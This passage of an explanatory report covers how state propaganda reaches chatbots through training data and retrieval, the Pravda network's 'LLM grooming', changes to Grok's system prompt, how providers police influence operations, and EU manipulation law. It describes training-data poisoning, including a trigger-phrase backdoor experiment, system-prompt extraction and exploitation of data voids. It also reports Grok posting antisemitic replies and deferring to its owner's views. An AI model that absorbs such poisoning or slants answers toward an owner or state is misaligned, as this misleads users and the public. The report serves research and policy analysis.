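*s* / √(*m* × *n*).

If a 400-sequence web page contained an entire 100-sequence article, it would score 100 / √(100 × 400), or 0.5. The researchers counted any score of at least 0.2 as a match, because web pages also contain advertisements and other clutter.

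About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official sites would miss most of the copies.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested what their models had memorised. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media, and the models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases. The models completed typical phrases from the rest of the Chinese web no more often. This is good evidence that the wording was in the commercial models' training data, though it did not necessarily come from a state website.

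The experiment that best isolates the effect used Llama 2 13b, an older open-weight model from Meta. The researchers trained one copy further on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and from the same dates, and a third on a random sample of other Chinese web pages. They then asked each copy 144 questions about China and compared its answers with the original model's.

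After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The comparison with unscripted news shows that the effect did not come merely from training on Chinese news about the same events. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it was a democratic country, while the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages still called it autocratic.

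This shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed ChatGPT's. Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese text, and the scripted articles were concentrated at the end. A commercial developer would normally mix them with far more text from other sources.

### The same question in two languages

If state media shape commercial models, the models' answers should be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which, and judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%. The pattern also appeared with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT and Chinese question-and-answer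 sites.

The researchers extended the test to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. If a country had little press freedom, models were more likely to favour its government in the country's own language than in English. Other differences between the countries may explain part of this correlation. Censorship also removes criticism from the web, so the slant may come from missing text as well as from propaganda.

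Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reran the audits because the originals had used models from 2023 and 2024. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom was associated with more favourable answers, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The newer models had also memorised much more of the state media's wording. Of nine current models, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. The cause could be its training text, the company's post-training, or Chinese rules on what chatbots may say.

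Anyone can look for this slant by asking a chatbot the same question in two languages. Tracing it to particular articles is much harder without the training data. A company could also silently translate every question into English, which would hide the difference between the answers, the most visible sign of the slant, without changing the model.

### What remains when newspapers block crawlers

State media are free to read and governments want them to spread, while many newspapers block the programs that collect text for AI companies. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured the result in web crawls from 2013 to 2025. They divided state-owned and publicly funded outlets into those that are independent, such as the BBC, and those whose editorial line a government controls, such as Russia's RT. Among English-language pages from all these outlets,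 the share from government-controlled ones rose from 39% to 93%.

The 93% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because state and public media together made up only 0.19% of all the English pages in 2025. It also leaves out private newspapers. The sharp rise since late 2024 came mostly from independent outlets disappearing from the crawls, not from governments publishing more.

The share can be much larger in languages with little other text online. State and public media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the dataset, and controlled outlets supplied 58.5% of those, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages. These outlets may not all be Chinese, since the researchers' 2025 classification also treats US government broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, as controlled.

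### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The company TigerWeb operates it, according to Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT*. The network publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, though its operators appear to have little interest in human readers. Many investigators believe its main purpose is to get Russian claims into AI systems, a practice they call "LLM grooming".

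There is some evidence that Russian propagandists have this aim. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda for Russia, said that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark describes a strategy but does not show that it works.

*Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, searched the Common Crawl archive for articles from the network's English-language site. It found 37 from November 2024 and about 40,000 from a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly crawl, they would make up 0.002% of its roughly 2 billion items. They could matter more for a subject that few other sites cover.

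DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" goes further than its evidence about Pravda. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model whose training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the test could not show whether any model had learned from them.

The lab found that the model could reproduce a January 2023 RT article almost word for word from its opening sentence. The article repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. In the same test, the model did not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Common Crawl never archived the articles on several sites from a pro-Chinese network, because those articles load only when a browser runs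 the page's code, which Common Crawl's program does not do.

DFRLab also cites a 2025 experiment in which as few as 250 malicious documents trained language models to produce gibberish when a prompt contained a rare trigger phrase. Making a model give a false account of a war is probably harder, because many other documents contradict it.

Developers can also use post-training to make a model reject propaganda it has absorbed. One of the six benchmarks on *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, the Institute of the Estonian Language's public leaderboard of language models, tests whether models reject propaganda. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the institute asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. The questions were neutral, biased or manipulative. Each answer got a score from 1, for repeating Russian talking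 points, to 5.

Anthropic's models ranked highest, while the French company Mistral's were in the bottom third. The models could not search the web, so the differences come from their training and post-training. A version of Claude graded the answers and may have scored other Claude models higher for their style, although disinformation experts validated its grading. The institute publishes its data and methods, so outsiders can check for this bias by having another model grade the same answers. The propaganda score is a better basis for comparison than the leaderboard's overall score, which averages only the tests that a model has taken.

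### The pages a chatbot retrieves

Outsiders can study retrieval more easily because many chatbots list their sources. In *AI-Amplified Narratives*, Siskind (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. In October and November 2025, FDD asked about 180 questions on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions over Taiwan, each ending with "Cite your sources." A third of the questions were neutral, and the rest were biased versions of those.

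FDD found state-aligned media in 57% of the answers and Al Jazeera, which is based in Qatar and mostly funded by the Qatari government, in 52%. If both percentages cover the same answers, only about 5% cited state-aligned media without also citing Al Jazeera. Li and colleagues also class Al Jazeera as state-controlled, so FDD's label is defensible. But FDD presents the result as propaganda serving America's adversaries, even though Qatar is an American ally.

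The Pravda network or the Russian state news agency TASS appeared in answers to 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine. When FDD asked Claude for the latest casualty figures in the war, it cited the Pravda network, which did not appear in the first 100 results of an ordinary Google search. Claude searched with Brave rather than Google, which may explain the difference.

A chatbot can cite state media without repeating propaganda. It might cite TASS for what a Russian minister said, or cite a claim to reject it. Siskind notes that answers are often more balanced than their sources, but worries that people who click the links to check an answer will land on propaganda.

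A chatbot's answer can depend heavily on the language of the question. In a November 2026 study, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence asked four AI services 54 questions about Latvia's parliamentary election in three languages. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) reports results from 18,263 answers, collected over ten weeks before and after the vote.

| Language of the question | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owned or influenced | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owned |
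|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4% | 1.4% |

Answers in Latvian had the fewest such sources, even though Latvian is a small language. Latvian journalists presumably wrote a great deal about their own election, so there were plenty of better pages to retrieve. The number of such sources seems to depend on how much reliable coverage a subject has in the language of the question, not on how many people speak that language.

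Li and colleagues tested how much a bad source changes a chatbot's answer by giving four older models articles to read before asking them which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. State media articles made the models' answers less accurate in 8 of 16 tests and more accurate in 2. Wikipedia articles improved accuracy in 7 of 8 tests, but the comparison favours Wikipedia because the researchers also used it as the answer key.

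The models' answers differed more between languages when the models read only one country's media than when they read media from every country that claimed the territory. However, mixing the sources reduced the answers' accuracy the most, so a search system that simply balances competing governments' claims is not a good substitute for reliable sources.

### Where reliable pages are scarce

Chatbots repeat Russian claims mainly when there is little else to retrieve, a gap that researchers at Microsoft call a "data void". *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. One test covered the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, which journalists all over the world had reported. Every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly attributed the massacre to Russia, while DeepSeek repeated the Chinese government's position.

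The chatbots did much worse on a false story that a Russian missile had killed a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen in Ukraine. Several repeated it as fact. Hansen did not exist, so no reliable outlet had written about him before Russian media invented his death, and a search for his name would return mostly the false story.

Blocking the Pravda sites did not solve the problem, since some chatbots that had stopped citing them by May 2025 still repeated the same claims from other sites. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells AI companies data for blocking false claims. However, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, who are independent researchers, reached a similar conclusion about data voids when they tested four chatbots for the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in 2025. Only 5% of the answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred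 to Pravda sites, mostly where better sources were lacking. In many of those cases, the chatbot warned that the source was disputed.

### Why the percentages differ so much

NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated Pravda's claims a third of the time, more than six times the rate in the study by Alyukov and colleagues. The choice of questions can easily produce such a gap. If *v* is the share of questions that fall into data voids, *a* is the rate of false answers to those questions, and *b* is the rate for all others, the overall rate is

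*v* × *a* + (1 − *v*) × *b*.

Suppose a chatbot gives false answers to 40% of questions in data voids and 2% of the rest. If 80% of the test questions fall into data voids, it will fail 32.4% of the test. If only 10% do, the same chatbot will fail 5.8%.

NewsGuard based its test on 15 false claims that had appeared on Pravda sites. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the result doesn't measure how often chatbots give false answers overall, or even about Ukraine. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) used only four questions, all containing Kremlin messages. It found that Grok cited propaganda sources most often and Gemini least, but four different questions could easily have changed the order.

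Researchers also measure different things. An answer that cites TASS but rejects its claim counts as a failure if they are counting citations, and as a success if they are testing accuracy. Readers can learn little from a percentage unless the researchers publish their questions and scoring rules.

Measuring what ordinary users encounter would require a random sample of their questions, which only the providers have. Outsiders can see the sources listed with the answers they receive, but not how the search system ranked the pages it left out. Researchers can at least find a false post on social media and count its shares, whereas a false chatbot answer in a private conversation leaves no public trace.

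### Changes to Grok's instructions

An owner can change what a chatbot says through its system prompt, without waiting for a search engine or a new training run. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, provided several examples in 2025. In February, users got it to reveal its system prompt, which included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

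On May 14, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI acknowledged that a change had steered the chatbot towards a specific political topic. The company called the change unauthorised but did not name the person responsible. It promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

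In early July, xAI published a new prompt for Grok with an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims it could support. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised. It mainly blamed a separate change, active for about 16 hours, that had added old instructions for Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and Poland's digital minister said he would report the company to the European Commission. The incident did not stop the American government from announcing a defence contract worth up to $200 million for xAI less than a week later.

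That same month, the new Grok 4 displayed its searches, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that the model, when asked what it thought, had inferred that it should look for its owner's views, and the company changed the prompt. If that explanation is right, a chatbot can follow its owner's politics without being told to.

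Outsiders caught these changes because they were crude. A prompt that made Grok slightly more favourable to one party would be much harder to notice, just as most people in the covert version of the bookshop noticed no bias. Publishing the prompts helps, but nobody outside the company can confirm that the published text is everything the model receives. Post-training is even harder to inspect because it changes the model's parameters and leaves no instruction to read. An auditor could ask the model the same questions before and after an update, but would need the company's records to learn why the answers had changed.

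### Governments that set the rules

China directly regulates what chatbots say. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The measures forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

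A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, turned these duties into tests. A provider needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. It needs another 500 that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. To comply, a company therefore needs a chatbot that gives acceptable answers about politics rather than one that simply avoids the subject.

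The rules are public, but companies generally don't publish their question lists. Outsiders can compare a Chinese chatbot's answers with those of foreign ones. Where the company has released the weights, they can also run the model themselves, which can help them separate the model's behaviour from the effects of filters on the company's website. These tests don't show whether a particular answer came from the training text, the company's caution or a regulator's request. The measures don't apply to services offered only abroad, but a company that releases one model everywhere may give foreign users the same answers.

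A March 2026 proposal in Russia would restrict foreign chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to protect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", according to Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security* (2026). The restrictions would leave Russians more dependent on models that their government can regulate directly.

The United States has used federal purchasing to influence what chatbots say. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under it, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can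 readily see them.

The order does not restrict what chatbots may tell the public, but a company that sells the same model to agencies and consumers may find it cheaper to change the model for everyone. The order's idea of neutrality is contestable, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to avoid and gives no comparable example from the right. The order does address a real failure. In 2024, Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after users found historical inaccuracies in them. Google attributed the errors partly to its efforts to show a diverse range of people.

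Companies can show that they comply by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and test results, and the order tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. These documents give officials more information than the public has, but not enough to check everything that post-training has changed. Contracts must also make a company pay for removing its model if an agency cancels because the model broke the rules. That gives the company a reason to train its model to avoid answers that officials might dislike, even if nobody asks it to. Comparing a model's political answers before and after July 2025 might show a shift, but not whether the order caused it, because companies update their models for many reasons.

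## How model providers police influence operations

A provider shapes what its chatbot says and decides what customers may use it for. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid covert influence operations and employ investigators to look for them. Their safeguards include written rules, refusals, detection, bans and sharing evidence with other companies.

### From rules to shared evidence

OpenAI restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and separately bans covert influence operations. It defines these as operations that conceal their purpose or who is responsible for them, so an operation can break the rules even if everything it publishes is true. OpenAI also blocks access from China and Russia, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but operators in all three countries have got around these blocks with virtual private networks (VPNs).

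Providers enforce some rules by having the model refuse requests. But the decision to refuse must rest mostly on the conversation, and a request for a comic strip about electricity bills could come from a teacher, a consumer group or a foreign propagandist. Refusals work best when a request reveals its purpose or attacks a named person.

Detection systems look for patterns across many requests and accounts, which gives them more evidence than a single request would. One request for a short political comment is weak evidence of an influence operation, but hundreds of requests from the same template, along with requests for code that logs in to many social media accounts, are suspicious. After each investigation, Anthropic adds the operator's habits to its automated detection systems. It also bans the accounts and tries to identify the organisation behind them.

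Providers then share indicators, such as web addresses, account names and server details, so that other companies can find the rest of the operation. Sharing these may do more good than the ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes posts from a single AI-generated batch, some of which got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none. The popularity of the posting accounts probably explains much of the difference. An operator can replace a banned chatbot account in minutes, but replacing a social media account with a large following takes much longer.

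Sharing information helps only if the recipient acts on it. DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that X had largely withdrawn from the industry's information-sharing by early 2024. Her former team at the Stanford Internet Observatory found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified as part of influence networks, including 81 linked to China.

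A provider and a social network also hold different evidence. The provider sees instructions, rejected drafts and often the operation's internal paperwork, but not what happens after the material is published. The social network sees the finished posts, the devices and internet addresses behind them, and how users react. Outside researchers lack most of this data but can follow an operation across several platforms.

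### Chinese accounts and American data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 10, 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, both probably from China. The operators of the first group, which OpenAI calls "Data Center Bandwagon", generated comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills.

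The operators based some of this material on a real regional newspaper's reports on capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. They asked ChatGPT to blame data centres for the rising auction prices and to stress that households would end up paying. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the results with links to genuine news stories.

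The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, used VPNs and posed as Americans. The language and the VPNs are weak evidence of an influence operation, because a Chinese-speaking Virginia resident who disliked data centres might also write in Chinese and use a VPN. The documents they gave ChatGPT are stronger evidence. They had it edit work reports, and they uploaded a document about influencing public opinion and setting up accounts that would evade detection. One report described a plan for a Facebook operation with believable everyday personas, paid advertisements and backup accounts.

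OpenAI concluded that the operators probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The same accounts tried to harass Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". Harassing a dissident fits a government client better than posting about electricity does. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. OpenAI did not name the company or publish the work reports, so outsiders cannot check this attribution.

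The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and short comments that criticised American tariffs and technology policy. The operators asked for the cartoons to show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. One user described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters who flood a platform. Some requests used the language of China's police and security agencies, but OpenAI could not establish where the operators worked. OpenAI did not link this group to the contractor behind the data-centre posts.

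OpenAI also connected the second group to X accounts that claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Some of these accounts reposted the group's material, and accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. That suggests coordination, but OpenAI's models do not appear to have written the claims about compromised data.

Hardly anyone seems to have noticed either campaign. OpenAI placed the second in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, and most of the posts it found had little or no visible engagement. It found no evidence that the data-centre campaign had spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own activity.

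### A provider with an interest in the debate

OpenAI needs more data centres, so it had a commercial interest in how the public saw people who opposed them. The Next Web (2026) called the report's timing convenient. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive* warned that the story could help AI developers portray genuine local opposition as foreign misinformation.

Some investors and politicians had already raised the possibility of foreign influence in the debate over data centres. NPR reported in *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Michigan Public, 2026) that Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned for Utah, had accused a local nonprofit and a political consultancy of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it. The nonprofit's revenue in 2024 was about $200,000, in line with the previous decade. In early June, the chairman of the House energy committee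 had asked for a briefing on foreign influence in the debate.

Many Americans had their own objections to data centres. In an August survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 61% opposed new ones in their area, up 12 percentage points since February and March (Axios, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, 2026). A Harvard/MIT poll found less opposition, with 32% opposed and 40% in favour (Axios, *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, 2026). Neither poll is evidence that a few unread posts created the opposition.

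Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that the operation had tried to interfere, but OpenAI had seen no sign of success. These remarks weaken the charge that OpenAI exaggerated the threat to discredit its critics.

The bans are also easy to defend, because the operators were pretending to be Americans. The same rule would cover fake Americans who praised data centres. OpenAI's explanation of why the case mattered is weaker. It called AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership and described the operation as testing narratives against it. That is a political argument about data centres, and the bans can be justified without it. OpenAI also dismissed the claims about compromised user data as "entirely false", but readers have to take the company's word about its own security.

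X made the need for outside scrutiny clearer in August, when it announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only about 200 of them (0.1%) had posted about American AI and energy policy, and X did not report how many people had seen those posts. According to DiResta, the Clemson researcher Darren Linvill reconstructed some of the activity and found that it had essentially no audience.

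DiResta argues that independent researchers should examine such cases because OpenAI and X both have "skin in the game". In 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts from six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. About 84% of the tweets (592,333 of 705,864) had received no likes. Publishing figures like these makes it much harder to present a large operation as a successful one. A chatbot provider would have to protect personal information in users' prompts, but it could let vetted researchers inspect the prompts under confidentiality rules.

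### Judgement without democratic oversight

Critics also question whether companies should have this power. In September 2026, after Anthropic published its latest misuse report, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun said companies like Anthropic and OpenAI were in an uncomfortable position. People expect them to decide what is safe, he said, and so to make value judgements for a whole society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". His comments appeared in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story that also covered cyberattacks and biological research.

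Anthropic says it publishes its findings because it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. It hopes they will help other developers recognise similar activity and give governments and civil society a clearer view of it. OpenAI gives much the same reason. Neither company was replying directly to Thickstun, and disclosure only partly answers him. It lets the public criticise a decision afterwards, but the company still writes the rule and decides who has broken it.

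The objection is weak when a user impersonates a real activist or invents 250 commenters, but stronger when a provider decides how much help a legitimate candidate or lobbying group may get, because a strict rule may hurt a small campaign that can't afford professional writers. If a government made that decision instead, officials could use it against their opponents. An independent body that reviewed a sample of bans and refusals would partly avoid both problems.

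### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Rules and bans deal with how people use a model. Leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they test models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed how their frameworks treat persuasion, in opposite directions.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a severe risk. It gave the highest risk rating to a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), took effect in April and tracked three categories, which did not include persuasion. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and said it would instead handle it through its limits on political use, its investigations, and the Model Spec, which describes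 how its models should behave.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi found this unconvincing. He accepted that many problems of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think that relieved OpenAI of responsibility. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

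In May 2026, OpenAI returned persuasion to one of its formal lists of risks, now under the name "harmful manipulation". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, includes harmful manipulation among four systemic risks and explicitly mentions influence operations. The framework sets capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

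The Preparedness Framework may change again, for a reason unrelated to persuasion. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting it after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write that a model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. To study this, the company randomly assigns people to a comparison group without AI or to a model that steers them, explicitly or less directly, then measures their attitudes and behaviour. Google DeepMind (2026)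 calls the threshold exploratory.

The April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold. A model that reaches it generally needs a safety case before external release, meaning a documented argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The new version also adds lower "tracked" levels for some dangers, but not for manipulation, so a model could become considerably more manipulative without triggering these extra steps.

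OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for most of the known operations, because writing comic strips or staff reports doesn't require an exceptionally persuasive model. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns changes in people "over the course of interactions with the model", so it might not cover a model that wrote millions of fake posts.

But monitoring is a poor substitute for testing a chatbot that talks to the public. Post-training can make a model more persuasive, as probably happened with GPT-4o, and a company that didn't test for this could release the model without knowing. Providers also can't monitor open-weight models that people run privately.

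Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider that similarly capable public models have few safeguards when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. This is a reasonable way to estimate marginal risk, but it means one careless release can lower the standard for other developers.

### What refusals and bans leave undone

Models often refuse only part of a request. A user in the "Tech and Tariffs" group asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out warnings. ChatGPT gave roughly 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not explain how to collect it. In an operation in the Central African Republic, Claude objected to the political criteria in a scheme for scoring journalists. The operator kept using the criteria under neutral names.

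Even a complete refusal may not stop an operation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports described a much larger effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on the operators' own computers.

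Those reports also gave OpenAI much of what it knows about the effort. If it had banned the user immediately after the refusal, it might never have seen them. But an operator who keeps an account can keep using it, so a provider has to weigh the value of learning more against the harm it may be allowing.

Banned operators can open new accounts. Anthropic expects the person behind the Bangladeshi fake-news network to try, and has built detection systems around that operator's methods. Operators can also divide work between several companies' models, so each provider sees only part of the campaign. Sharing indicators can help providers reconstruct the campaign, but only if each recognises its own part as suspicious.

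The published cases can't show how well this policing works, because they leave out the operations that providers missed and the innocent users that providers banned. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable. Better evidence would include the number of bans, how long each operation ran before its ban, and how many users successfully appealed. A provider could also hire outsiders to run mock operations on its service without warning its investigators, then publish the share that the investigators caught.

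## Laws on manipulation, disclosure and advertising

Lawmakers have begun to make some of the decisions that critics do not want left to companies. Some laws ban manipulation that causes harm, while others require labels or limit the personal data that a campaign or shop may use.

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU, including systems from abroad. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 has banned certain practices, including manipulation (point (a)) and the exploitation of vulnerable people (point (b)). A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

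To prove a breach of point (a), an authority has to show that:

1. someone placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it;
2. the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
3. these techniques were meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or did so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
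4. the result was significant harm to them or to others, or was reasonably likely to be.

In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets these conditions. They do not bind courts, and in them the Commission recommends a narrow reading because the fines are so high. However, the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. A model might learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from people's ratings of its answers. A system like the reward model in the Levers study, which picked the reply it predicted would change a person's opinion most, could therefore break the ban even if its developer never chose a manipulative technique.

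Ordinary factual errors generally do not count as deception if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. The Commission is stricter about systems meant for sensitive areas such as health and elections.

Under point (b), an authority has to show that a system exploited a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It must still prove distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it need not prove that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. Extreme poverty counts as such a situation, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may also count. Loneliness does not, although exploiting it could violate point (a).

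The Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect in July 2026, left both bans in place. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans took effect on December 2, 2026.

### Applying the ban to two chatbots

Suppose a European retailer used the covert assistant from the bookshop experiment, which had instructions to promote sponsored books without customers noticing. Suppose also that a political party offered a voting guide it called neutral, with hidden instructions to favour the party's candidate and invent facts when useful.

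| What an authority must prove | Covert shopping assistant | Disguised political chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sale or use of an AI system | Easy to show | Easy to show |
| A banned technique | The hidden instructions and slanted descriptions | The hidden sponsor and invented facts |
| A distorted decision | More sponsored choices than with a neutral assistant | A shift in voting intentions, since ballots are secret |
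| Significant harm | Unlikely for a cheap book, possible for a bad loan | Uncertain |

The bookshop experiment compared the covert assistant with a neutral one, which is the kind of evidence an authority would need for the third condition. The authority would not have to prove that any particular customer had been misled, because a likely effect on an average person is enough. The statements would not all have to be false either, since EU courts have held that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way.

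The case would probably fail on harm. A customer who ends up with the wrong €7 novel has lost very little. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but says the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. A shop that manipulated ten million customers into spending an extra euro each might still not break Article 5. If the same assistant sold unnecessary insurance to older people with reduced cognitive capacity, the loss of savings could be large enough, and point (b) would probably apply.

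Consumer law fits the bookshop case better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm. But Zac and Gal point out that consumer law has traditionally focused on false claims, omissions and identifiable advertising, whereas a chatbot can steer people by choosing what to show and how to describe it. The covert bookshop left out an obvious fact, the sponsorship, but a chatbot that favours expensive brands without being paid to would be a harder case. Zac and Gal suggest considering a legal duty for such assistants to act in the user's interest, which would cover both cases.

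A political chatbot that hid its sponsor and invented facts would fall outside what the European Commission calls lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to judge. A chatbot that gave accurate information and named the party behind it would be legal under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, even if it changed many votes.

The harm requirement is again the main obstacle. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and says broader harm to society may compound these. A changed vote does not clearly fit any of them. An authority could argue that deceiving voters damages their rights and the election, but the party could reply that the Act requires significant harm to people. The case would be much easier if the chatbot had incited violence, which the Commission gives as an example of significant harm.

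### Disclosure and marking under Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure in every case it covers, without requiring proof of harm. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page lists separate duties for providers and for deployers, who are the organisations or people using a system professionally.

Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, recordings or videos. They must also disclose when text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest is AI-generated.

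These duties began to apply on August 2, 2026, though the Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking their output. The whole article is now in force. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in June, as one recognised way to comply with the marking and labelling rules.

The rule on text has a large exception. Deployers do not have to label an article if it has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the reviewer has to examine the article's substance, not just its spelling.

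LKM's 70 fake newsrooms would have struggled to meet this condition if their software published articles that nobody had read. A state newsroom might meet it more easily, because an editor at a Russian outlet could read Claude's draft closely, make it more misleading and accept legal responsibility for it. A regulator could object that editorial control should include checking facts, but would then have to judge the quality of the editing.

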